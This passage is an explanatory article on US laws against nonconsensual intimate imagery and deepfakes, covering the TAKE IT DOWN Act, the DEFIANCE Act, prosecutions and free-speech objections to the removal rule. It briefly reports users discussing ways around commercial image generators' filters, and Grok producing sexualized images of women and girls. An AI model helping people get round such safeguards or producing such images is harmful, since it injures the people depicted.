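# The TAKE IT DOWN Act and state deepfake laws after the Taylor Swift images

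## The Taylor Swift images and the bills in Congress

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a United States federal law enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish nude or sexual images of a real person without that person's consent, whether the images are authentic or fabricated. It also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The usual name for this material is nonconsensual intimate imagery. It includes deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings of real people fabricated or altered with software, now usually generative AI. Many states have their own laws, and Congress has spent several years on bills that would let victims sue. Accounts of this legislation tend to start with the spread of fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift in January 2024.

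### The images on X

The images reached a mass audience on X (formerly Twitter) on 24 January 2024. Gizmodo, citing the news site 404 Media, reported that they came from a Telegram group whose members traded abusive fake images of women. The research firm Graphika later traced them to the message board 4chan. Members of the Telegram group had discussed ways around the filters on commercial image generators. Microsoft's Designer was suspected of being the tool used, and Microsoft then tightened its safeguards.

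It is harder to tell how many people saw the images than most accounts suggest. The most quoted figures come from The Verge and were repeated in pieces such as Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. They describe one post by a verified user that drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts and stayed up for about 17 hours. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million views and 260,000 likes in the 19 hours before X suspended the account. X counts how many times a post is displayed, so neither view figure is a count of people. It is safe to say that the images drew tens of millions of views in under a day.

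Swift's fans reported the posts in bulk and flooded the related hashtags with concert footage. X suspended accounts, but the images kept circulating, as CJR (2024) noted a week later. On 27 January X blocked searches for Swift's name, then restored them two days later.

### What the law offered in January 2024

A legislature can punish the person who publishes such an image, let the person depicted sue, require the platform to take it down, or ban the tool that makes it. In January 2024, federal law gave Swift very little help in any of these ways.

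Federal criminal law already covered realistic AI-generated sexual images of children. Protection for adults varied from state to state, Duffy reported for CNN when the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. No federal law had made it a crime to do what the verified user on X did.

Congress had already created a federal right to sue in 2022, in a provision now found at 15 U.S.C. 6851. It lets a person sue anyone who discloses an "intimate visual depiction" of them while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that they had not consented. The phrase covers images of listed body parts, such as the genitals or the female nipple, and of listed sexual acts. But Congress wrote the provision for authentic images and did not mention fabricated ones. A woman whose face someone had pasted onto a stranger's body would have had to persuade a court that the picture counted as a depiction of her own body.

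A suit against X was even less likely to succeed because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. A victim who sues a platform over a user's upload will normally lose at the outset, even if the platform knew about the image and left it up. Section 230 also protects a service that removes material in good faith. It has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but none for ordinary civil claims under federal statutes. A bill that gives victims a new right to sue therefore does not by itself let them sue the platform.

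As for the tools, no federal law stood in their way. Microsoft changed Designer because it chose to.

### Morelle's bill

A bill to fill part of this gap was already in Congress. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, first filed his Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act as H.R. 9631, in the Congress that ended in January 2023. He refiled it as H.R. 3106 in May 2023, eight months before the Swift images spread, and as H.R. 1941 in March 2025, this time with Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican.

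The 2025 text of the *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates both a civil claim and a criminal offense. The civil part lets a person depicted in a realistic fake sue whoever disclosed it, if the discloser knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded her lack of consent. She can recover the defendant's profits from the image, punitive damages and legal costs, plus either her actual losses or a flat $150,000 in liquidated damages, which she can claim without proving her losses. Consent counts only if she gave it in a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the image, and consent to making an image does not cover its release. Labeling the image as fake is not a defense.

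The bill exempts good-faith disclosures to the police and in legal proceedings, disclosures meant to help the victim, and matters of legitimate public concern. It adds that a person's fame does not by itself make an image a matter of public concern. Without that sentence, the obvious defense against a suit by Swift would have been that her fame made the images a matter of public concern.

The criminal half is drafted less carefully. It would punish anyone who discloses a fake, or threatens to, with intent to "harass, annoy, threaten, alarm" or do serious harm to the person's finances or reputation. Knowledge or reckless disregard of the likely harm would also be enough. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten if one could reasonably expect the image to affect a government proceeding, the administration of an election or foreign relations, or to facilitate violence. Unlike the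 civil half, the criminal half has no public-concern exception and does not require that the person depicted did not consent. It defines "consent" but does not use the word anywhere else. An intent to annoy is a low threshold for a speech crime, and a court would probably have scrutinized it closely.

The bill treats platforms leniently. It does not require them to remove anything, and it shields services that remove fakes in good faith or give others the technical means to block them, which largely repeats Section 230. Since Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions, a prosecutor might have used the new crime to charge a site that knowingly kept an image up, but nothing in the text suggests that Morelle intended this.

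The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act has not come to a vote. ProPublica's bill tracker lists 58 cosponsors for the 2023 version, 54 of them Democrats. The only action it lists after the bill's introduction is its referral to the House Judiciary Committee the same day. The 2025 version also stalled in that committee.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The Swift episode led directly to a bill called the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act, or DEFIANCE Act. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 30 January 2024, six days after the images spread, with Lindsey Graham, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who has been the subject of sexual deepfakes, leads it in the House with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican.

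Durbin sought to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected on 12 June 2024, Axios (2024) reported. The Senate passed the bill the following month, but it died in the House. Durbin reintroduced it in 2025, and the Senate passed it again without objection on 13 January 2026. According to Garcia, in *AOC's bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*, an outcry over sexualized images of women and girls made with Grok, the AI tool built into X, had given the bill new momentum.

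U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* extends the 2022 right to sue to cover fakes, whereas Morelle's bill creates a separate claim for them. The person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed the fake, made or kept it with intent to disclose it, or knowingly asked for and received it. In each case, the defendant must have known of the lack of consent or recklessly disregarded it. A further clause covers people who make a fake and show it to nobody, if they also knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it was likely to harm the person depicted.

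That clause would matter to someone like Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student. A family friend had made sexual fakes of her and some 80 other women, and she knew of no law against what he had done, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), a report from an activist site. Under Morelle's bill, a victim has no claim until someone discloses the image.

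The definition covers a fake only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic image. A label or an obviously joking context does not exempt a realistic fake, but a crude picture is not covered. Some of the Swift images might not have met this test, such as one that paired her with Oscar the Grouch, a puppet from *Sesame Street*.

The flat damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to, or directly caused, an actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The plaintiff could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. To establish the profits, she would only have to prove gross revenue, and the defendant would have to prove any deductions. A court could add punitive damages and order the defendant to destroy the image. It could also let the plaintiff sue under a pseudonym and keep the images in its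 own custody, which matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to bring a case that will draw attention to the images. She would have ten years to file from her discovery of the violation or her eighteenth birthday, whichever is later.

According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, Lummis objected in 2024 that the bill was too broad and would expose platforms to a large number of lawsuits even when they were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. That objection looks weak against the 2026 text, which leaves existing federal law in place, including Section 230. The bill also disclaims any effect on intellectual property law, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to use Section 230's intellectual property exception. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, supports the bill because it targets the people who make and spread the images and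 leaves the platforms alone.

The title of the Fox News video *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* overstates what the DEFIANCE Act does, because the bill doesn't mention AI companies. A company whose generator made a fake on a user's instruction could argue that it had not "knowingly produced" the image. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act* also lists Microsoft as a supporter.

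The more serious weakness is practical. Congress concedes in the bill's findings that victims may be unable to identify who made the images, and the bill gives them no new way to find out. Even if they can identify the person, that person may have no money. Many of the people who make these images are teenagers, and a victim is unlikely to collect much of a $150,000 judgment against a classmate with no assets.

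### Why the House has not voted

In May 2025, Axios (2025) reported that advocates saw the DEFIANCE Act as being on a "gliding path." The Senate has since passed its bill, but the House had not voted on it by 2 December 2026, when Semblen still listed it at the House desk. The House version has been in the Judiciary Committee since 21 May 2025.

Ocasio-Cortez at first pointed to the committee. "I think we just gotta ask Jim Jordan," she told The Independent in July 2026, referring to the Ohio Republican who chairs it. Jordan called the bill very important but acknowledged that no committee action was planned. Later that month, Politico published a different explanation, relayed in Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Four people working closely on the legislation said Republican leaders did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential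 run in 2028. *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026) reports that she has since made much the same argument.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told Garcia in January that he was "certainly in favor of" the bill, though he still had to find the votes. Wheeler reports in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It* that Johnson told reporters in July he supported the bill but was unsure where it stood in committee.

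Politico's account may be slanted, because its sources were anonymous and want the bill to pass, which gives them an interest in embarrassing the people holding it up. But Lee, a Republican with no obvious reason to help Ocasio-Cortez, spoke of her "growing concern" and said that the matter should not be "a barrier to us getting a vote." No one in the House leadership has objected to the bill's content. Semblen found only eight members of Congress on record about the bill, none of them against it.

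Rivalry with Ocasio-Cortez cannot fully explain the inaction, though, because the same committee has not acted on Morelle's bill either, and she is not its lead sponsor. The rivalry might explain why the leadership has not bypassed the committee. The Senate's bill is already at the desk, and Johnson could schedule a vote on it without waiting for Jordan. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* treats Johnson's decision as the only remaining obstacle.

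Paris Hilton, the media personality, returned to the Capitol on 17 November 2026 to press for that vote, ten months after her first appearance there, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. An ex-boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was 19, and she says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her now exist. Her team found sexual deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women in Congress. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had found 25 in a search of 11 websites in December 2024. The two teams may not have searched the same places, so the tripling reported by YAC News is a poor measure of growth. If the House does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again in both chambers.

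### The bill that passed

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. It would make it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, and require platforms to remove them, but it did not include a right to sue. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, too late for the House to act before that Congress ended, and passed it again in February 2025.

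The White House then backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Melania Trump joined Cruz at a roundtable with victims, where House leaders, including Johnson, promised to advance the bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *House Leaders Pledge to Advance 'Take It Down' Act*). President Trump mentioned it in his March address to Congress. More than 100 organizations supported it, including Meta, TikTok and Google. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

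The Swift images explain the DEFIANCE Act reasonably well, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act less so. The DEFIANCE Act was introduced within a week of the images, though its sponsors had probably started earlier, since a bill that amends an existing statute clause by clause is seldom written in six days. Morelle had drafted a bill to address the problem more than a year before the incident, and it still did not advance, which suggests that public anger over Swift was not enough to move Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, Cruz's bill, had advantages that Morelle's lacked. The first lady campaigned for it, the large platforms supported it, and it went through the House Energy and Commerce Committee instead of Judiciary.

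The Act's supporters centered their campaign on Elliston Berry, a Texas high school student, rather than on Swift. In the autumn of 2023, before the Swift images existed, a classmate took a picture from Berry's Instagram account, used AI to make her appear nude, and shared the result on Snapchat. Berry was the first lady's guest at the March address and attended the signing. Swift's celebrity surely helped make the subject familiar to legislators and voters, but the Act's removal rule fits Berry's experience far better than Swift's. X took down the most notorious Swift post in 17 to 19 hours, well within the 48 that the Act now allows, while Berry spent eight and a half months trying to get her images off Snapchat.

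## The federal crime of publishing intimate images

The criminal provisions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect the day Trump signed it, a year before platforms had to comply with the removal rule. Section 2 of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) punishes both publication and threats to publish, with different rules for authentic and forged images and for adult and minor victims. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) counts seven separate offenses.

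### What the prosecution must prove

In every publication case, the prosecution must prove that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish an "intimate visual depiction" of an "identifiable individual." The first term comes from the 2022 right to sue. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) explains that it includes images of uncovered genitals, pubic areas, anuses and post-pubescent female nipples, and of the display or transfer of sexual fluids. It also includes images of sexually explicit conduct. A person is identifiable if she appears at least partly in the image and her face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark, is displayed "in connection with" it.

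A digital forgery is an intimate visual depiction that someone has created or altered with AI, software or any other technological means. It must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole.

When the victim is an adult, the next element depends on the kind of image. For an authentic image, the defendant must have made or obtained it when he knew, or had good reason to know, that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That test makes little sense for a forgery, which shows a scene that never took place, so the element is instead that she did not consent to its publication. Consent means an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization," free from force, fraud or coercion. A woman who agrees to pose for a picture, or sends one to a partner, has not consented to its publication by doing so.

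The prosecution must also show that the victim did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. Congress presumably meant this to exclude commercial pornography. Miers, a law professor who opposes the Act, points out that the phrase could refer to the body parts or acts shown rather than the particular image. On that reading, a woman who had ever sold nude pictures of herself would lose the Act's protection. A court could avoid this result by asking whether she had exposed the particular scene, which she almost never will have done if the image is forged.

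The crime also requires that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to borrow the Supreme Court's test, under which speech is of public concern if it relates to a political or social concern of the community or is a subject of legitimate news interest. The lack of public concern is an element of the crime, so the government has to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, though Miers calls it a carve-out that depends on prosecutors' discretion.

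Finally, the poster must intend to cause harm, or the publication must cause the victim psychological, financial or reputational harm. Ms. Magazine's *How the Take It Down Act Tackles Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn* warns that this will let offenders escape, because distress and career setbacks are seldom clearly documented. The worry is reasonable where the poster acted out of lust or carelessness and the victim would rather not testify. But a prosecutor who can prove intent does not have to prove harm, and a victim can describe her own distress to a jury.

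For images of minors, the prosecution has to show that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. It does not have to prove the elements on consent, privacy, public concern and harm that apply to images of adults. Miers fears that this could make it a felony to publish a family bathtub photo with a mocking caption. The case is far-fetched, but the definitions don't rule it out.

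The Act exempts police and intelligence work. It also exempts good-faith disclosures to the police, in litigation, or for medical, scientific or educational purposes, as well as disclosures meant to help the person depicted. It does not cover images that count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which older laws punish far more heavily. The offense involving minors therefore mostly covers nude images that are not sexual enough to fall under those laws.

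One exception looks like a drafting mistake. It protects anyone who publishes an image "of himself or herself" nude or engaged in sexual conduct. Read literally, it could protect a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner.

The maximum prison terms are low by federal standards:

| Offense | Adult victim | Minor victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing an authentic image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
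| Threatening to publish an authentic image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A threat to publish intimate images is a crime only if the defendant made it to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. After a conviction for publishing, the court must also order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of the images, any proceeds and the equipment used.

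### The Swift images and other test cases

Nobody can face charges under the Act for what they posted in January 2024, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If someone posted the Swift images on X today, her face would make her identifiable, she would not have consented, and X would count as an online service. Each image would also have to show nudity or a sexual act of the kinds the Act lists, so a suggestive image would not qualify.

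The Act's test is whether "what is depicted" is a matter of public concern, and the invented sexual acts in the images were not, even though the spread of the images was news. The defense might argue that Swift's fame made the images a matter of public concern, and the Act lacks the sentence in Morelle's bill that rules out this argument. A poster could also say that he admired Swift and meant her no harm. The government would then probably need evidence from her of the distress or damage she suffered.

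The hardest element is whether a reasonable person would find each image indistinguishable from an authentic one. A court could read this as a question about visual quality, in which case a photorealistic image would qualify even if the scene was absurd. Or it could give weight to the words "viewed as a whole" and ask whether a reasonable viewer would think the image authentic. A flawless picture of Swift in an impossible situation might then be legal, as might one with "AI-generated" printed across it. The DEFIANCE Act would cover a realistic fake even if it was labeled, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such provision. Under either reading, a jury would have to consider the images one by one, and could convict over some and acquit over others.

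A stylized drawing of Swift is not a digital forgery, however degrading it is, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A fake photograph of her in a bikini, even a convincing one, shows none of the listed body parts, so it is not an intimate visual depiction unless it shows a sexual act. Some of the sexualized images that people made with Grok fall outside the federal crime for the same reason.

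An image of a realistic nude body with no face or other recognizable feature fails the identifiability test. A name in the caption may not be enough to meet it, since the Act refers to the person's face, likeness or characteristics. A clothed portrait of the person posted next to the image probably would be enough, because the Act requires only that the person's face be displayed "in connection with" the image.

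The Act covers only publishing intimate images and threatening to publish them. Making an image is not a crime under the Act, although Miers describes it as criminalizing creation. The man who made fakes of Molly Kelley and about 80 other women would have broken it only if he had published them or threatened to.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a fake sent to only one person, because it does not define "publish." The Congressional Research Service notes that the dictionary meaning, "to make generally known," would exclude a private email or direct message, although at least one federal court has treated Twitter direct messages as publishing under another part of the same statute. If a court found the word ambiguous, it might apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. Excluding private messages would seriously limit the Act, since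 a fake sent to a woman's employer can harm her as much as one on a public website.

### The Strahler case

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, and prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with calls, voicemails, texts and online posts. He sent them real and AI-generated nude images of themselves, threatened rape and mentioned their home addresses. He made pornographic videos that appeared to show one woman with her father, and sent them to her co-workers. He also demanded nude photos from the women's mothers, threatening to circulate fakes of their daughters if they refused.

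*Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's July 2026 report for the newsletter Court Watch, reconstructs how the case began. A woman who had ended a relationship started receiving the messages from unknown numbers. She told her friends, including Strahler, who texted back that his heart hurt to see it happen to her. She went to the police in Hilliard, a Columbus suburb, and two days later Strahler admitted to them that he had sent the messages. He received a municipal charge and an order to stay away from her. By April 2025 he was sending the images to one of her co-workers. Police searched his phone and found that he was targeting other women he had dated.

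Strahler also put the faces of boys from his community into obscene AI-generated videos. Prosecutors say he created more than 700 images of real and animated people and posted them to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. They say investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone. The phone held more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models. The FBI arrested him in June 2025.

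On 8 September 2026 the court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act can account for at most two of those years. Beck lists four counts: one of publishing digital forgeries of adults, two of cyberstalking, and one for the material involving children. Cyberstalking ordinarily carries up to five years a count, while producing obscene images of child sexual abuse carries five to 20 years. Without the count involving children, Strahler's maximum would ordinarily have been 12 years.

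Older laws can lead to the same sentence without the Act. In July 2026, a 20-year-old in Iowa who had made AI-generated sexual images of real girls was also sentenced to 15 years in prison. He was convicted of receiving child pornography and of 11 counts of cyberstalking (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, *Montezuma man sentenced to 15 years in federal prison*, 2026).

The forgery count against Strahler was also limited to what he published between 19 May 2025, when the Act created the crime, and his arrest the following month. But the Act made publishing the fakes of adult women a federal crime in itself. A single post can be enough under the Act, whereas a cyberstalking charge requires a course of conduct. Cole notes that Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes.

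Because Strahler pleaded guilty, no jury had to apply the definition of a digital forgery. The two sides might have disputed whether the images met it. Beck reports that the first victim told the fakes from the authentic pictures because the fakes looked glossy and mismatched and the body did not look like hers.

### Other prosecutions

Beck counted two more criminal cases by July 2026, both from Brooklyn. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced them on 20 May 2026 in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Prosecutors accuse Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, of publishing at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography depicting about 90 women. They accuse Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, of publishing about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, including private individuals. Beck reports that one of Hernandez's albums used graduation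 pictures from a high school yearbook. The announcement mentions only charges under the Act, so each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

The government has also used the Act's criminal provisions against websites. In June 2026 it seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges. Section 230 does not block the use of the Act's criminal provisions against websites, but to convict an ordinary social network, prosecutors would still have to prove that the company knowingly published the image.

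These cases offer the first hints of how prosecutors read "indistinguishable." Visitors to a site called CFAKE presumably knew the images were fake, yet a federal judge found probable cause to believe that the site was violating the Act. Hernandez's albums allegedly contained ordinary pictures that morph into nude ones, so anyone who watched the whole sequence could see the manipulation. Prosecutors seem to be asking whether the image looks real, not whether anyone believed it. But a judge deciding on a warrant hears only the government's side, and Hernandez's lawyers could argue that an image is not "indistinguishable" from a real one if viewers can watch it being altered.

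Beck concludes that the Act has given prosecutors a useful tool against prolific and persistent offenders, but questions how well it will work against isolated ones, such as an ex-boyfriend or a classmate who makes a few images of one person. The cases so far support that doubt. Shannon and Hernandez allegedly had dozens of victims each, and Strahler had at least six and continued after the police intervened. Federal prosecutors have limited time for an offense with a two-year maximum, and they seldom charge juveniles, as many of the classmates are. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts consider these cases increasingly difficult to prosecute.

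Three cases in 14 months are too few to settle the matter, since federal investigations are slow and the crime was new. In June 2026 federal prosecutors in Georgia charged Anthony Belford with cyberstalking, rather than under the Act, for allegedly posting AI-generated nudes of one college student. This isn't evidence for Beck's view, because the conduct described in *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, 2026) ended in March 2025, two months before the Act became law.

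### Whether the crime is constitutional

No defendant is publicly known to have challenged the crime under the First Amendment, though a motion in one of the pending cases could easily have gone unreported. Because the crime depends on what an image shows, the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech. The government would then have to show that the law is the least restrictive means of advancing a compelling interest.

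Precedent favors the government. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld their states' laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery, most of them under strict scrutiny, although one of the six decisions is not binding precedent. The Congressional Research Service finds much the same safeguards in the federal crime: a demanding mental-state requirement, a focus on identifiable people, and exceptions for matters of public concern and for images in which an adult had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group that backed the bill, calls the federal crime narrowly tailored.

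Miers objects that a person can be guilty of publishing an authentic image if he only should have known that it was private, and that a publication that causes harm can be criminal even if he intended none. Public figures suing for defamation, by contrast, have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Her objection has some merit, but Illinois's law also relies on what the defendant should have known and requires no intent to harm, and the state's highest court upheld it in *People v. Austin* (2019). The court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, so the decision helps the government less than a ruling under strict scrutiny would.

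The forgery offense is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The state courts were largely protecting people's privacy in real images, and a fake reveals nothing private about the person in it. The government would have to rely on other harms, such as damage to her reputation and the humiliation of having others treat a fabricated sexual image as her. The requirement that a forgery be indistinguishable from an authentic image helps the government because it limits the crime to images that could deceive and excludes caricature. But if prosecutors apply the law to fakes that every viewer knows to be fake, as they may be doing with CFAKE, the deception argument weakens and they have to rely on humiliation, which courts have been much less willing to accept as a reason to punish speech. Miers also worries about political satire. A realistic sexual fake of a politician would require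 courts to decide how the public-concern element applies, and the Act has no separate exception for parody.

Cole notes that a federal appeals panel held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects a person who privately possesses AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home, if it depicts no real child. The ruling should not help defendants under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers only images of real people and does not punish possession.

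Many of the Act's critics had few objections to the criminal offense. In a letter to senators quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, groups including TechFreedom and the Freedom of the Press Foundation acknowledged that the criminal provisions have "appropriate exceptions" for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern. They objected that Congress had left those exceptions out of the removal rule.

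## The 48-hour removal rule and the free-speech objections

The groups that signed that letter objected to section 3 of the Act, which has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. Under section 3, the person in an image only has to write to the platform to have it removed, which is far less than a prosecutor has to do to prove the criminal offense.

### What victims could do before

Before the rule, a victim could report an image under the platform's own policy, but the platform was free to ignore the report. If she had taken the picture herself, she could send a copyright notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), though she had to give her name and address. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from a copyright suit.

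Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, compared how X handled copyright reports and nonconsensual nudity reports. The team, based mainly at the University of Michigan, used AI to make 50 realistic nude images of people who do not exist and posted them on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity and did not respond to those reports.

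The researchers tested only one platform and deliberately kept the audience for the posts small. X might act faster on an image that thousands of people are reporting, as it did with the most notorious Swift post. Still, a 25-to-0 result is hard to attribute to chance.

The audit also provides evidence for critics of fast removal. X granted all 25 copyright claims, even though they were probably invalid because American copyright law generally does not protect images made entirely by AI. In an interview with Hindi (2026) for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Qiwei, the audit's lead author, said that legal pressure was "the part of TAKE IT DOWN that could work," but that a law requiring fast removals "risks creating collateral damage."

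### One request, step by step

A student who finds a fake nude picture of herself on an online forum can use the removal rule only if the forum is a covered platform. Congress defined that as a website, online service or app that is open to the public and exists mainly so that users can share their own material, such as messages, pictures, videos, games or audio. A site that publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate imagery in the regular course of its business also counts.

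Congress excluded broadband providers, email, and services that mainly offer material they have selected themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section, from the Act's definition of a "covered platform." It did not expressly exclude private messaging or cloud storage. In a guide for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) conclude that the definition likely includes messaging and gaming platforms. They add that it seems to apply service by service, so a company may have to comply for a forum that is only a small part of its business.

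The student can file the request herself or authorize someone else to do it, such as a parent or lawyer. She does not need an account on the forum, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's note for companies. The request must be in writing and contain four things:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image, such as a link
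- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform check
- contact details

The Act does not require her to swear to any of this or prove her identity. The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request and include weekends.

Within that time the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies." That excludes cropped versions, which are not identical, and copies the platform has never come across. Qiwei told Hindi that the law "still leaves survivors doing the work." If someone uploads the picture again a month later, the student probably has to file again, although WilmerHale advises platforms to keep tools that prevent re-uploading. She also needs a separate request for every other site.

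It is not quite certain that the rule covers her picture, because the picture is a fake. The criminal provisions deal separately with "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries," but the removal rule mentions only intimate visual depictions. Mary Anne Franks is a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), which has campaigned for laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery since 2013. In *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (2025), a podcast with DiResta and others, she argued that the rule therefore "wouldn't apply to deepfakes." The Congressional Research Service sets out that argument and a better one against it. Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so a rule that covers depictions should cover forgeries too. On that reading, the rule may even cover crude fakes, since the word "indistinguishable" appears only in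 the definition of a digital forgery.

If the forum does nothing, the student can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, but the Act gives her no right to sue the forum. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a platform that fails to "reasonably comply." The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's warning letter of 20 May 2026. Under the agency's general statute, each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so the total penalty for ignoring one request could be far higher.

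The forum might answer that Section 230 protects it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not specify how the removal rule and Section 230 interact, and that the FTC might have to argue that the Act implicitly repealed part of Section 230. A court would probably agree with the FTC, because otherwise the rule would be unenforceable against most of the platforms Congress wrote it for.

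### Lawful images

CCRI's opposition matters especially because Franks drafted the model for much of the criminal offense. Tech Policy Press' *A Victory for Survivors or Bittersweet News* quotes her calling the removal rule "a poison pill" that "will likely end up hurting victims more than it helps." One of her main complaints is that the rule covers far more than the offense does.

The rule applies to any intimate image of an identifiable person published without that person's consent. Congress left out the public-concern test, the harm requirement, and the exceptions for purposes such as medicine and education. Nobody could be convicted for posting a news photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners, but any recognizable prisoner could demand its removal. In their letter to senators, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) as *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025),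 the 12 groups warned that platforms would have to remove "consensual, constitutionally protected speech."

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, went further and wrote that the rule covers "potentially any images involving intimate or sexual content." This is an exaggeration because the image still has to show one of the listed body parts or sexual acts. In another post, EFF gave the example of a fake video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, which had played on monitors at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Platforms don't have to remove that video because it shows nothing on the list.

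Supporters answer that victims cannot wait for a careful legal analysis. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from the domestic violence network NNEDV, lists harms that delay can cause, including harassment, damaged reputations, and threats to victims' jobs and housing. Losing a post is also much less serious than going to prison, which is a fair reason for a lower threshold for removal. And some platforms ban most of this material anyway. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, who worked on content moderation at Facebook, said on the podcast that intimate imagery there was "kind of coming down regardless." The rule matters more on sites such as X that allow consensual nudity. Conner expected legal pornography and other consensual intimate images to be most at risk of removal.

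None of this explains why Congress omitted an exception for matters of public concern, which it had already drafted for the criminal offense. The omission also makes the rule harder to defend in court. Franks expects challengers to argue that the rule is vague and that it is overbroad, meaning it restricts too much protected speech along with the speech it may restrict. The state rulings that favor the criminal offense would help the government only a little, because the Congressional Research Service identifies the removal requirements as the main difference between the Act and the state laws those courts upheld.

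### The incentive to remove

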